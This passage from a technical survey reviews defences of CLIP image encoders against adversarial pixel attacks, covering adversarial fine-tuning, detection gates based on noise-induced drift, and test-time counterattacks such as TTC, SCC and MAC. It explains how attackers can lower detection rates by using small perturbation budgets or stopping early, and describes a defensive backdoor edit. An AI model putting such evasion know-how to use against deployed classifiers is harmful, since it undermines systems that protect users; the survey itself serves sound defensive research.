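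Trained on ImageNet and tested on 15 datasets, this method reached 62.1% clean accuracy and 44.3% robust accuracy under the same 20-step attack. Of the three older methods, FARE had the best clean accuracy, at 59.7%, and PMG-AFT had the best robust accuracy, at 39.7%. Combining five hierarchies raised the new method's clean accuracy to 62.5%, compared with 64.9% for plain CLIP, and its robust accuracy to 45.4%. These test results are better evidence of robustness than the theory, because the fact that margins in hyperbolic space can be arbitrarily large does not limit how far a pixel change can move an embedding.

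Subspace alignment applies a similar idea to groups of images. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, trained TeCoA on ordinary images and on augmented versions of them. On test images, robust accuracy fell faster for the augmented versions as the budget grew. The team's own method treats an image and its augmentations as one group and computes the covariance matrix Σ of their embeddings, scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to about 1. It then applies

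ψ(Σ) = I − (I − Σ)^η

which turns each eigenvalue λ into 1 − (1 − λ)^η. With η = 20, an eigenvalue of 0.2 becomes 0.99 and one of 0.001 becomes 0.02. The result is close to a projection onto the group's main directions, and it avoids a slow and sometimes unstable matrix decomposition.

Training brings this matrix closer to the one for the class prompt and 20 paraphrases of it. It also pushes the matrix away from other classes and from negated prompts such as "This is not a photo of a dog", and aligns attacked groups with clean ones. In principle, this protects any embedding in the subspace, including those of augmentations unseen in training. The benefit depends on new images falling within these subspaces, which a few augmentations per image cannot guarantee.

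### Attacks on the text

The attacks described so far alter only the image. In a classifier with fixed prompts, the attacker usually cannot change the text, but a search engine or moderation tool may accept text from outsiders. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces MMCoA for such cases. It fine-tunes both encoders with two losses, one matching attacked images to clean texts and the other matching attacked texts to clean images.

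Zhou's team used 100-step PGD on the image and BERT-Attack on the text. BERT-Attack replaces important words with plausible alternatives that shift the embedding. The table shows ImageNet accuracy (%) after fine-tuning on the same dataset.

| Encoder | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 59.2 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| TeCoA | 63.3 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| MMCoA | 67.8 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

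TeCoA barely helps against altered text because it never trains the text encoder. MMCoA's advantage over TeCoA is smaller on datasets with few classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, MMCoA scored 84.5% under the combined attack, compared with 79.5% for TeCoA, but it scored half a percentage point lower than TeCoA under the image attack alone.

### Beyond the training budget

In August 2026, Malik and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 versions of TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE on 12 datasets with PGD-10. The last two columns of the table below average Dong's results for ImageNet-trained encoders over the same 12 datasets, under 20-step PGD. All figures are percentages.

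| Encoder | Malik: clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 | Dong: clean | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 67.0 | 8.8 |
| TeCoA | 43.15 | 26.40 | 4.73 | 0.12 | 52.9 | 40.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 45.66 | 30.67 | 5.63 | 0.13 | 58.2 | 41.6 |
| FARE | 54.41 | 22.83 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 61.5 | 40.9 |

In Malik's comparison, TeCoA lost 23 points of clean accuracy and gained protection only against the weakest attack. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it classified fewer than 5% of images correctly. FARE kept the most clean accuracy of the three but had the lowest robust accuracy at every budget.

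Dong's encoders did much better at 1/255. Their attack seems to have been somewhat weaker, since it left plain CLIP with 8.8% accuracy instead of 3.4%. But an attack cannot affect clean accuracy, which was 7 to 13 points higher in Dong's results. The encoders must therefore differ, even though they have the same names.

Training on ImageNet does not by itself explain this. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested an ImageNet-trained TeCoA on ViT-B/32, and its clean accuracy averaged only 41.3% over the same 12 datasets. Training with a large perturbation budget lowers clean accuracy, which could explain Nie's low figure. It is a poor explanation for Malik's encoder, which should then have been more robust at 4/255. Malik's encoder has low clean accuracy and almost no robustness at 4/255, which fits a smaller training set and a small budget, such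 as the Tiny-ImageNet and 1/255 that Ma's team used.

Robustness depends on the amount of training data. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on just one ImageNet image per class, TeCoA averaged 4.6% accuracy under the combined attack and MMCoA 4.9%, compared with 4.6% for plain CLIP. Names like "TeCoA" and "FARE" describe a training method, so a robustness figure means little without the training set, training budget and starting weights.

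### Larger models and the choice of attacker

At first sight, Nie and colleagues' results suggest that attacks barely affect ImageNet-trained encoders and that larger encoders do even better. The table shows average accuracy (%) across 16 datasets, with PGD-10 at 1/255 as the attack.

| Model | Plain CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
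| ViT-B/32 | 60.5 | 39.8 | 38.8 | 45.3 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.6 | 43.6 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.8 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 54.6 |

The attack lowered these encoders' accuracy by one or two points, whereas TeCoA lost 13 points and FARE 21 in Dong's comparison. It even raised the ViT-L/14 TeCoA encoder's accuracy at identifying aircraft models from 10.6% to 15.1%. An attack that follows an encoder's own gradients should not improve its accuracy, so Nie's team most likely prepared the altered images against plain CLIP and then gave them to the fine-tuned encoders.

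If so, the table shows that attacks on plain CLIP rarely transfer to a fine-tuned encoder, but it doesn't show that larger models resist direct attacks better. Larger models do have higher clean accuracy, but fine-tuning reduces it by almost as much as in smaller models. TeCoA loses 20.7 points on ViT-B/32 and 19.9 on ViT-L/14, while FARE loses 15.2 and 13.3, respectively.

The starting weights may differ too. On StanfordCars, Nie's ViT-B/16 FARE encoder scored 70.7% on clean images, against 65.2% for plain CLIP. FARE trains an encoder to imitate the original encoder, so a gain of 5.5 points suggests that this one started from a different pre-trained CLIP. If so, more or better pre-training data could explain part of its performance.

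The comparison between fixed and adaptive defences also depends on which model's weights the attacker uses. In Malik's tests, the fine-tuned encoders' accuracy collapsed, which suggests that the attacker used those encoders' weights, while the test-time defences faced images prepared against plain CLIP. The fixed defences therefore probably faced a better-informed attacker. Nie's ViT-B/16 FARE encoder, apparently tested on images prepared against plain CLIP, kept 65.4% accuracy on general object datasets at a budget of 4/255, close to its clean accuracy of 66.6%. Malik's FARE encoder scored 0.87% at the same budget. The models and datasets differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of this size.

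### When to start from a fine-tuned encoder

A fine-tuned encoder makes most sense when attackers are likely to learn how the system works, for instance because it is a public product or uses published code. Its robustness is in the weights, so it does not disappear when attackers know them. Dong's ImageNet-trained encoders still classified about 40% of images correctly at 1/255 under what appears to be a direct attack. That figure comes from PGD alone, and a stronger attack such as AutoAttack could lower it.

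Plain CLIP with an adaptive defence is the better starting point when attackers are unlikely to know about the defence and clean accuracy matters most. It is also better for fine-grained classes far from the training data, unless the operator has labelled images of those classes. Fine-tuning on the target data can prevent much of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training. Zhou's TeCoA encoder, trained on CIFAR-10, reached 95.9% clean accuracy on that dataset, compared with 88.6% for plain CLIP and 75.9% for Dong's ImageNet-trained version.

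FARE suits an encoder that several applications share, because it keeps the embeddings closest to the originals. For a classifier with a fixed list of classes, TeCoA and its successors can use the class texts to widen the margins. MMCoA justifies its extra training only when outsiders can supply text. With any of these methods, the operator should train at the largest perturbation budget that keeps clean accuracy acceptable on the intended data, then attack the finished encoder directly at that budget and at several larger ones.

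Xing and colleagues report that adding their counter-perturbations, an adaptive defence, to fine-tuned encoders further improves robustness. But thresholds chosen for plain CLIP will probably not suit these encoders. FARE in particular trains the encoder so that its embeddings change little when pixels change slightly. The same noise should therefore cause less drift, so a gate that measures drift needs a new threshold.

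## Telling attacked images from clean ones

An adaptive defence that corrects every image does more harm than good if most incoming images are clean. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik and colleagues ran the same embedding correction with and without a gate, using CLIP ViT-B/32 on 12 datasets. Correcting every image cut clean accuracy from 66.5% to 50.6%, while adding a gate that left apparently clean images alone kept it at 62.7%. But the gate also left some attacked images uncorrected, which lowered accuracy under a defence-unaware PGD-10 attack at 1/255 from 55.9% to 47.4%. On these figures, the gate improves overall accuracy unless more than about 59% of incoming images are attacked.

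Most gates score an image by adding noise or applying a mild transformation, then measuring how its embedding or prediction changes. Clean and attacked images overlap on most of these scores, so a threshold that catches more attacks also flags more clean images.

### Stability under weak noise

Xing and colleagues add uniform random noise n to the image and measure the drift of its embedding as a fraction of the embedding's length:

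τ(x) = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

With added noise of 1/255 or 4/255, attacked images drifted less than clean ones, an effect the TTC paper calls false stability. The TTC defence therefore treats low drift as the sign of an attack. It adds noise of up to 4/255 and computes a counter-perturbation only if the drift, τ, is below 0.2.

One explanation of false stability uses a first-order approximation. For small noise n, the embedding drifts by about ‖J(x)n‖, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. PGD has already moved the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and random noise has almost no component in that direction. This argument is incomplete because random noise has almost no component in any single direction, whether the image is attacked or clean. False stability requires smaller derivatives in many other directions too, which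 the argument doesn't establish. The effect itself is an empirical finding, based on 100 images per dataset attacked at 1/255.

The table shows how TTC's threshold affects average accuracy (%) over 16 datasets. The attacker is defence-unaware and uses PGD-10 at 1/255.

| Threshold for τ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 61.5 | 18.1 |
| 0.20 | 59.8 | 39.2 |
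| 0.30 | 54.2 | 43.9 |
| 0.40 | 47.8 | 44.5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by 5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 12. The best threshold differs between datasets. On CIFAR-10, TTC's clean accuracy at 0.2 was exactly the same as with random noise alone, which suggests that the gate almost never flagged a clean image. But at 0.2 it missed many attacks, since raising the threshold to 0.4 increased robust accuracy from 28.8% to 52.4%. On ImageNet, 0.2 was already too high for many clean images, and clean accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 59.3% for random noise alone.

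Adversarially fine-tuned encoders produce embeddings that drift little under noise, even for clean images, so Xing's team still used the original CLIP encoder to compute τ when they added TTC to the fine-tuned models.

### Instability under strong noise

False stability holds only for weak noise. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues increased the noise step by step and found that attacked images eventually drift much further than clean ones. This reversal occurred with uniform and Gaussian noise, with changes in colour and geometry, and at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The gap between clean and attacked images was much wider under strong noise than under weak.

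Their explanation is that clean images lie in broad regions of the embedding space where neighbouring points have similar meanings, so noise moves them gradually. PGD pushes an image into a small pocket outside these regions. Weak noise leaves the embedding in the pocket, while strong noise moves it out and back towards the clean region. In the team's plots, the displacements of attacked and clean images overlapped under noise of 48/255. The effect largely disappears in adversarially trained encoders, so this signal is of little use on them. Its disappearance fits the explanation if adversarial training removes such pockets.

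The resulting gate adds strong noise to the image and triggers a correction if the drift is high, which is the opposite of TTC's rule. On eight fine-grained datasets, it raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC and from 68.4% to 73.2% for AOM, which normally corrects every image. The attack was PGD-100 at 4/255, and the attacker did not know about the defence. This average weights clean and attacked images equally, so it understates the importance of false alarms where attacks are rare.

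Brahma and Biswas, in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, combine weak and strong noise in one score, the relative drift:

r(x) = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

d_low and d_high are the distances the embedding moves under the weaker and the stronger noise. An attack tends to reduce d_low and increase d_high, and both changes raise r. If a clean image's embedding moves 0.30 under the weaker noise and 0.39 under the stronger, r is 0.3. If an attacked image's embedding moves 0.25 and 0.50, r is 1.0.

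The value r seems to measure how early the drift levels off as noise increases, which fits the picture of pockets better than any approximation that holds only close to the image. Brahma and Biswas suggest instead that r captures second-order effects, meaning the curvature of the encoder's response around the image, but the measured values fit this poorly. *ReACT-CLIP* uses noise with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 5 and 13 brightness levels. If drift grew in proportion to the noise, r would be 1.5, and a second-order term would normally push it higher. Yet about three-quarters of clean images have an r below 0.35, so the weaker noise must already move their embeddings most of the way that the stronger noise does.

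The Brahma-Biswas defence, DefendCLIP, corrects an image only if r exceeds a fixed threshold, which was 0.35 in the *ReACT-CLIP* tests. The distributions of r for clean and attacked images overlap, so it sometimes corrects clean images. These false alarms reduce accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Brahma and Biswas found that, without any attack, the defence lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 72.7% on Food101 and from 42.6% to 31.1% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Accuracy on Caltech101 stayed at about 86%.

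### Shifts in a common direction

The direction of the drift also carries information. *ATAC* flips an image horizontally and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees each way, which gives five altered views. If dᵢ is the shift between the original embedding and that of view i, and d̄ is the average shift, the score is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d̄)

A score near 1 means all the views shift the embedding in the same direction. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in its defence, DBD. DBD defines the shifts with the opposite sign, which leaves the cosines unchanged. It uses a wider range of transformations, including crops, JPEG compression, noise and blurring, and keeps only the views for which CLIP's prediction is most certain.

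Both papers give the same reason for the signal. An attack depends on a precise pattern of pixels, which most transformations partly destroy. Each view of an attacked image therefore moves back towards where the clean image would be, while the views of a clean image don't move towards any common point.

A simple model shows what the score measures. Suppose each shift has a common part of length c and an individual part of length s, with all these parts at right angles to each other. Then

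S = √((c² + s²/n) / (c² + s²))

If five views have no common part, S is 0.45. ATAC's gate opens when S exceeds 0.85, which requires a common part about 1.4 times as long as the individual parts. The score also depends on the number of views. An image at the threshold with five views would score 0.83 with ten, so the gate would stay closed. This may partly explain why ATAC's robust accuracy fell by about 10 points with ten views at the same threshold, while clean accuracy rose slightly.

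Clean shifts are less scattered than the explanation suggests. ATAC's clean accuracy collapsed at thresholds of 0.7 and below, so many clean images must score above 0.7. In the model, this requires a shared part at least three-quarters as long as the individual parts. Rotation probably moves the embeddings of many images in a similar way, attacked or not.

Attacked and clean images separate well under standard attacks. For ATAC's five views, the area under the ROC curve was close to 1 on every dataset tested. This area is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Liu and colleagues found clearly separate peaks for clean and attacked ImageNet images when the attack was PGD-100 at 4/255 on ViT-B/32. In both papers, the attackers did not know about the defence.

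ATAC's robustness depends heavily on the choice of transformations. On samples from five datasets, under defence-unaware PGD-10 at 4/255, its robust accuracy was 76.6% with its usual views but 2.7% with changes of colour, contrast and brightness. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the gate probably failed to open. Random flips and rotations, each applied with a probability of one half, gave 33.1%. A view left unchanged has no shift and adds nothing to the score S, so one such view out of five limits S to 0.8, below the threshold.

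The signal also depends on the attacker's objective. ATAC's robust accuracy over six datasets was 81.4% under ordinary PGD, 54.1% when PGD stopped as soon as CLIP gave a wrong answer, and 35.4% when the attack aimed at a chosen wrong class. The early-stopped and targeted attacks tend to move the embedding less, so the views share less of a common shift. Accuracy was 37.5% under an attack that pushed the embedding away from its original position without using the label. Under that attack, the shifts can agree well and still not point to the right class, so the low figure may reflect a failed correction rather than a missed attack. All of these attacks were on plain CLIP at 4/255.

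### Changes in the predicted probabilities

A mild transformation can also change CLIP's answer. *ReACT-CLIP* applies a slight random rotation, shift or scaling, followed by blur, noise and colour changes. It then compares the class probabilities before and after, p and q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

J(x) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ), which measures how much one distribution differs from another. J is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and at most log 2, about 0.69, which it reaches if the two distributions don't overlap. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog". If a clean photograph of a cat goes from 95% "cat" to 90%, J is 0.005. If an attacked photograph goes from 99% "dog" to 60% "cat", J is 0.25.

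J tends to be high for images near the boundary between two classes, where CLIP's low temperature turns a small change in cosine similarity into a large change in probability. Weak attacks often leave images near a boundary, but clean photographs of similar classes often lie there too. A stronger attack can push an image so far into the wrong class that a mild transformation no longer changes the predicted class. J also requires a list of classes, unlike the scores that use only image embeddings.

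Malik and colleagues add J to the relative drift, r, and correct the image if the sum reaches 0.70. J alone can never reach this threshold, so the image must also show some relative drift. An image with an r of 0.45 would trigger DefendCLIP's gate, which is set at 0.35, but would trigger the combined gate only if J were at least 0.25.

The table gives the percentage of images that each gate classified correctly on ViT-B/32 across 12 datasets. The attacker is defence-unaware and uses PGD-10.

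| Score | Clean images passed | Caught at 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, threshold 0.35 | 74.22 | 85.15 | 99.87 | 99.99 | 100 |
| r + J, threshold 0.70 | 95.44 | 93.24 | 99.76 | 99.98 | 100 |

Adding J cut false alarms from 25.8% to 4.6% of clean images and caught more of the weak attacks. Changing the threshold for r could not have done both. At attack strengths of 4/255 and above, J made almost no difference because r already caught nearly every attack.

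These rates cover only images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly, about two-thirds of the total. Images that CLIP misclassifies are more likely to lie near a boundary, where J is high, so the false-alarm rate over all clean images may well exceed 4.6%.

### Why weak attacks are the hard case

An attack with a budget of 1/255 often succeeds by moving an image's embedding just past the boundary between two classes. The embedding stays close to those of clean images and responds to noise much as they do. A larger budget lets PGD move the embedding well past the boundary, which makes the attack more damaging to plain CLIP but easier to detect.

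With the combined gate, *ReACT-CLIP* reports higher robust accuracy at 4/255 (61.0%) than at 1/255 (58.5%) against the same defence-unaware PGD-10 attacker, even though the 4/255 attack is stronger. The researchers attribute the lower figure to weak attacks that the gate misses. Their threshold tests support this explanation, since raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 lowered accuracy at 1/255 from 59.6% to 55.3% but changed it by less than one point at 4/255 and above.

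Detection rates at large budgets can therefore mislead. An attacker who may change pixels by up to 4/255 can also change them by only 1/255. The gate catches 99.8% of attacks that use the full 4/255, but the attacker can lower that rate to 93.2% or less by making smaller changes. This can happen even if the attacker knows nothing about the gate and only prefers subtle changes or stops PGD early to save computation. Tests of a gate should include attacks at several budgets below the maximum, as well as attacks that stop at the first wrong answer.

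### Signals that the defender creates

Test-time padding (TTP), proposed in December 2025, adds a border around the image and compares the embeddings before and after. TTP flags the image as attacked if the cosine similarity changes by a large amount. Like the noise scores, TTP measures how far the embedding drifts, but it leaves the image's original pixels intact.

Backdoor as Probe, from September 2026, alters the model instead. A backdoor is usually a form of attack, in which someone modifies a model so that a secret trigger produces an output of their choice. Wang and colleagues plant one in CLIP's image encoder for defence, with the typical effect of an attack as the trigger. They build it as follows:

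1. Attack 1,000 ImageNet images with PGD-10 at 1/255. Record the activations that enter one weight matrix W in the encoder's sixth layer, for both the clean and the attacked versions.
2. Average the difference between attacked and clean activations. Keep only the part in the 256 directions where clean activations are weakest, and give more weight to the weaker directions. The result is the trigger t.
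3. Choose an output direction y that clean images also hardly use, derived from an arbitrary prompt such as "a white teapot".
4. Replace W by W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖². An activation equal to t now produces an additional output of exactly y.

For an image with activation h, the response along y is

p(x) = ŷᵀWh + (‖y‖ / ‖t‖) · t̂ᵀh

where ŷ and t̂ are y and t scaled to length 1. With the published settings, ‖y‖ is 40 and ‖t‖ is 5, so the edit multiplies the part of the activation along the trigger by eight. The gate flags the image if p(x) is at least 1.93.

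The formula also shows that detection doesn't depend on the backdoor. The activation h enters the layer before the edit takes effect, so an operator could compute the same score from an unmodified CLIP. Detection depends mostly on the trigger, whose construction resembles Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that separates two groups by dividing the difference between their averages by the variation within them. Accordingly, the choice of prompt made almost no difference, and four prompts gave average robust accuracies between 52.1% and 52.3% under PGD-10 at 1/255.

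An advantage of this probe is that its trigger comes from attacks at 1/255, the hard case for drift scores. It also adds little computation, since it reads an activation that the encoder computes anyway, while the drift and direction scores all need extra passes through the encoder. Processing a clean image took 3.75 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.37 for plain CLIP and 33 for TTC.

Wang's team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for clean ImageNet images, which fixes the false-alarm rate on those images at 5%. Their ROC curves for attacked images consistently have large areas underneath. Robust accuracy gives a rough lower limit on the detection rate, because the edited model answers almost no attacked images correctly unless the gate triggers a correction. On ImageNet, that limit is 39.6% under PGD-10 at 1/255. The actual rate is probably much higher, since many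 corrections fail.

The attacker in this test appears to have used the edited model's weights but ignored the gate and the correction, so it would have known slightly more than an attacker unaware of the defence. The probe also depends on its placement, and robust accuracy was considerably lower when the team edited an earlier or later layer.

### Choosing a threshold

Even a good gate raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker unaware of the defence has altered 100 out of 100,000 images at 1/255. At the rates for r + J, the gate catches 93 of them and also flags about 4,600 clean images, so only 2% of the flagged images are attacked. Rejecting every flagged image or alerting a person each time would be a poor policy in such a system.

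A false alarm matters less if it only triggers a correction, because a corrected clean image often keeps its class, so the threshold can be lower when the correction is gentler. In *ReACT-CLIP*, adding J to the gate avoided correcting 21% of the correctly classified clean images, or 14% of all clean images, but raised clean accuracy by only 2.9 points. Ignoring images that CLIP misclassifies from the start, roughly one in five of the avoided corrections would therefore have made a right answer wrong.

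An operator can set the threshold without any attacked images by scoring a few thousand clean ones and choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. The clean images need to come from the intended application, because the same threshold gave very different results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A new encoder, noise level or number of views also calls for a new threshold. An operator still needs attacked images to measure how many attacks the gate catches.

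## Changing the image before it is classified

Once a gate has flagged an image, a defence can try to undo the attack by changing the pixels, leaving the encoder and prompts as they are. The attacker raised the loss for the true label, but the defender doesn't know that label and so can't directly lower the loss again. Test-time counterattack (TTC), which Xing and colleagues presented in 2025, doesn't need the label because it only pushes the embedding away from where the attack left it.

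### The counterattack

TTC uses the incoming image x as its anchor and looks for a perturbation δ that will

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 4/255 for every pixel value i

where f is the image encoder. The algorithm applies PGD to this objective:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255. The search cannot start from the original image, where the distance is zero and its gradient gives no direction to follow.
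2. Measure the relative drift τ that this noise causes. If τ is 0.2 or more, stop and classify the noisy image.
3. Otherwise, take N steps that increase the distance, and project back into the budget after each one.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbation after each step, with weights proportional to exp(2j) for step j.
5. Add the average to the image and classify the result.

With two steps, the weights are 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%, so the last step dominates.

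The table shows average accuracy (%) for CLIP ViT-B/32 over 16 datasets. The attacker is defence-unaware and uses PGD-10.

| Attack budget | TTC steps | Plain CLIP, robust | TTC, robust | Plain CLIP, clean | TTC, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2 | 2.7 | 39.2 | 61.5 | 59.8 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 0.1 | 20.6 | 61.5 | 56.0 |

One dataset, EuroSAT, inflates the average clean accuracy. Images that pass the gate still receive the random noise, and on EuroSAT's satellite images that noise happens to raise clean accuracy from 42.6% to 53.2%. Without EuroSAT, the average loss in clean accuracy is 2.6 points with two steps and 6.6 with five.

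Xing and colleagues chose the number of steps to suit each attack, which an operator cannot do. Against attacks at 1/255, one or two steps are enough on most datasets, and further steps start to damage the image. Attacks at 4/255 need more steps, but using them lowers accuracy on clean images. Going from two steps to five lowered it from 49.4% to 34.0% on ImageNet and from 83.4% to 64.7% on OxfordPets. The team recommends no more than three steps when the attack is unknown, which leaves strong attacks only partly corrected.

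### Averaging over transformed copies

Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) is much simpler than TTC and nearly as effective against weak attacks. Other researchers developed it for ordinary image classifiers. It averages the model's output over altered copies of the image. Xing and colleagues used nine copies: a mirror image, four crops and the mirror image of each crop. Cropping and mirroring partly disrupt the attacker's pixel pattern and require no optimisation.

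In the same tests, TTE reached 33.3% robust accuracy at 1/255 and 7.8% at 4/255, with clean accuracy of 61.8%, slightly above plain CLIP. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy at 1/255 was 41.4%, against 28.8% for TTC. At that budget, TTC gives better overall accuracy than TTE only if more than about a quarter of incoming images are attacked. However, TTE is less predictable, with a standard deviation of 4 points in average robust accuracy across three runs, compared with 0.02 for TTC.

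### Away from the wrong class, but towards what?

Nie and colleagues object that TTC moves the image away from its attacked position without guiding it towards a good one. If an attack has moved an ImageNet photograph to the wrong class, moving it away from that class does not favour the right one among the 999 others. TTC probably works as often as it does because the attack has pushed the image into a small pocket of the embedding space, and the steepest way out often leads back towards the clean region. If the gate flags a clean image by mistake, TTC moves it away from the right class.

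Four later methods try to improve on TTC. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DOC, which searches in more directions. *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCC, which adds a probable class as a target. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) proposes MAC, which corrects two versions of the image and replaces TTC's gate. Nie's own method, contrastive spectral rectification (CSR), uses a blurred copy of the image as a guide.

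The table compares each method with TTC, using the TTC results measured or quoted in the same paper. Each cell gives robust accuracy and then clean accuracy, in per cent. All the attackers are unaware of the defence.

| Method | Model | Datasets | Attack | TTC | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOC | ViT-B/32 | 16 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 21.2 / 55.6 | 31.0 / 58.3 |
| SCC | ViT-B/32 | 16 | PGD-10, 1/255 | 39.2 / 59.8 | 51.7 / 60.2 |
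| SCC | ViT-B/32 | 16 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 20.6 / 56.0 | 27.9 / 60.4 |
| MAC | ViT-B/32 | 5 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 23.9 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 66.6 |
| MAC | ViT-B/32 | 10 | PGD-100, 4/255 | 6.8 / 56.6 | 45.2 / 58.7 |
| CSR | ViT-B/16 | 16 | PGD-10, 1/255 | 24.5 / 55.0 | 58.1 / 62.9 |

### A wider search

Jiang and colleagues start from a mismatch: the attack raises the classification loss, whereas TTC raises a distance. Following the distance gradient exactly can produce a perturbation that scores well on distance without undoing the attack. DOC therefore mixes a random direction into every step. It scales the gradient to length 1 (g), draws a random vector, removes the part of it that lies along g, and scales the rest to length 1 (r). The update is

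d = g + λr

m ← μm + (1 − μ)d

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(m))

Here λ sets the amount of exploration, and m is momentum, a running average that carries over earlier directions. DOC takes four steps of 3/255 within a budget of 4/255.

With 150,528 pixel values, a random vector is already almost at right angles to the gradient g, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. Removing the vector's component along g changes it very little, so DOC in effect adds random noise to the gradient. Since the update uses only signs, the noise mostly affects pixels where the gradient is weak. This probably keeps the perturbation from becoming too specialised, but the noise contains no information about the correct class.

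Adding only the new search to TTC raised robust accuracy from 21.4% to 31.8%, with almost no change in accuracy on clean images. Jiang's team tested the random direction and the momentum together, so it isn't clear which matters more. The improvement in clean accuracy comes from a softer gate, which blends the counterattack with random noise instead of switching it on or off. DOC still lowers clean accuracy on some datasets. On ImageNet, it scored 41.9%, compared with 59.7% for plain CLIP.

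The paper reports two sets of results against AutoAttack at 4/255. The first has DOC at 17.1% and TTC at 13.0%, and the second has them at 25.9% and 22.0%. DOC's gain over TTC is about four points in both, less than half its gain under PGD.

### A target class and two views

SCC answers the objection more directly, by guessing the right class and steering towards it:

1. Run five steps of TTC as a warm-up.
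2. Make two noisy copies of the result, one of them mirrored, and average CLIP's class scores over both.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities and sharpen them by squaring and rescaling. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.
4. Average the class text embeddings with these probabilities as weights. The result is the target t.
5. Go back to the incoming image and look for a new perturbation δ.
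6. Add δ, make two copies as before and classify by their average score.

In step 5, SCC maximises

4 · [cos(f(x + δ), t) − highest cosine with any class except the guessed one] + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The last term comes from TTC. The term in brackets pulls the embedding towards the target and away from the target's closest rival, because Liu and colleagues found that TTC often leaves an image near a strong rival of the correct class.

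Most of SCC's gain, however, comes from averaging over two copies. At 1/255, the target alone raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 39.8%, the copies alone raised it to 48.0%, and both together raised it to 51.7%. The target seems to help only when the guess behind it is fairly reliable, and a wrong guess makes step 5 pull the image towards the wrong class. Unlike TTC, SCC also needs a list of classes.

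The method also works on BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. On six medical datasets at 1/255, SCC reached 34.0% robust accuracy, compared with 10.6% for TTC. SCC lowered clean accuracy from 44.9% to 44.6%, while TTC lowered it to 39.3%.

### A gate that opens for strong attacks

MAC makes one altered version of the image by slightly rotating, shifting and rescaling it, and sometimes by adding blur or noise or changing its colour. It then counterattacks the original and the altered version separately, taking four steps of 2/255 on each and limiting the perturbation to 8/255. In Kim and Um's formula, the perturbation of one version has no effect on the embedding of the other, although they describe the two versions as guiding the counterattack jointly. The versions only interact at the end, when MAC averages their class scores.

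Before that, MAC multiplies each perturbation by a weight between 0 and 1:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.7) / 0.01))

where d is the relative drift of the embedding under another random transformation of the same kind. As in the strong-noise gates, a large drift signals an attack. The weight is graded in principle, but it rises from 0.12 at a drift of 0.68 to 0.88 at 0.72, so in practice it is close to an on-off switch.

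The new gate explains most of the improvement. When Kim and Um replaced its drift measure with TTC's noise measure, MAC's robust accuracy fell by 37.7 points. Leaving out the rotation, shift and scaling reduced it from 45.2% to 6.0%, presumably because the drift then rarely reached 0.7. Using two versions of the image instead of one added only about 5 points. These results weaken the objection to TTC, because much of its failure under strong attacks seems to come from a gate that stays closed, and an unguided push can recover many images when it is applied.

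In the same paper, raising the counterattack budget from 4/255 to 16/255 cut TTC's robust accuracy on ViT-B/32 from 6.8% to 1.3%, although a larger budget should help the defender. TTC's gate also explains this drop, because it draws its noise from the same budget. Stronger noise causes more drift while the threshold stays at 0.2, so more attacked images pass as clean. MAC's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 46.2% over the same range.

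MAC's 38-point lead over TTC in the table overstates the difference, because Kim and Um ran TTC at its default settings, which suit attacks at 1/255. The lead is 13 points in the five-dataset comparison, where the TTC figures come from Xing's five-step version. MAC's robust accuracy dropped to 17.5% when the attacker optimised against it.

### A blurred copy as a guide

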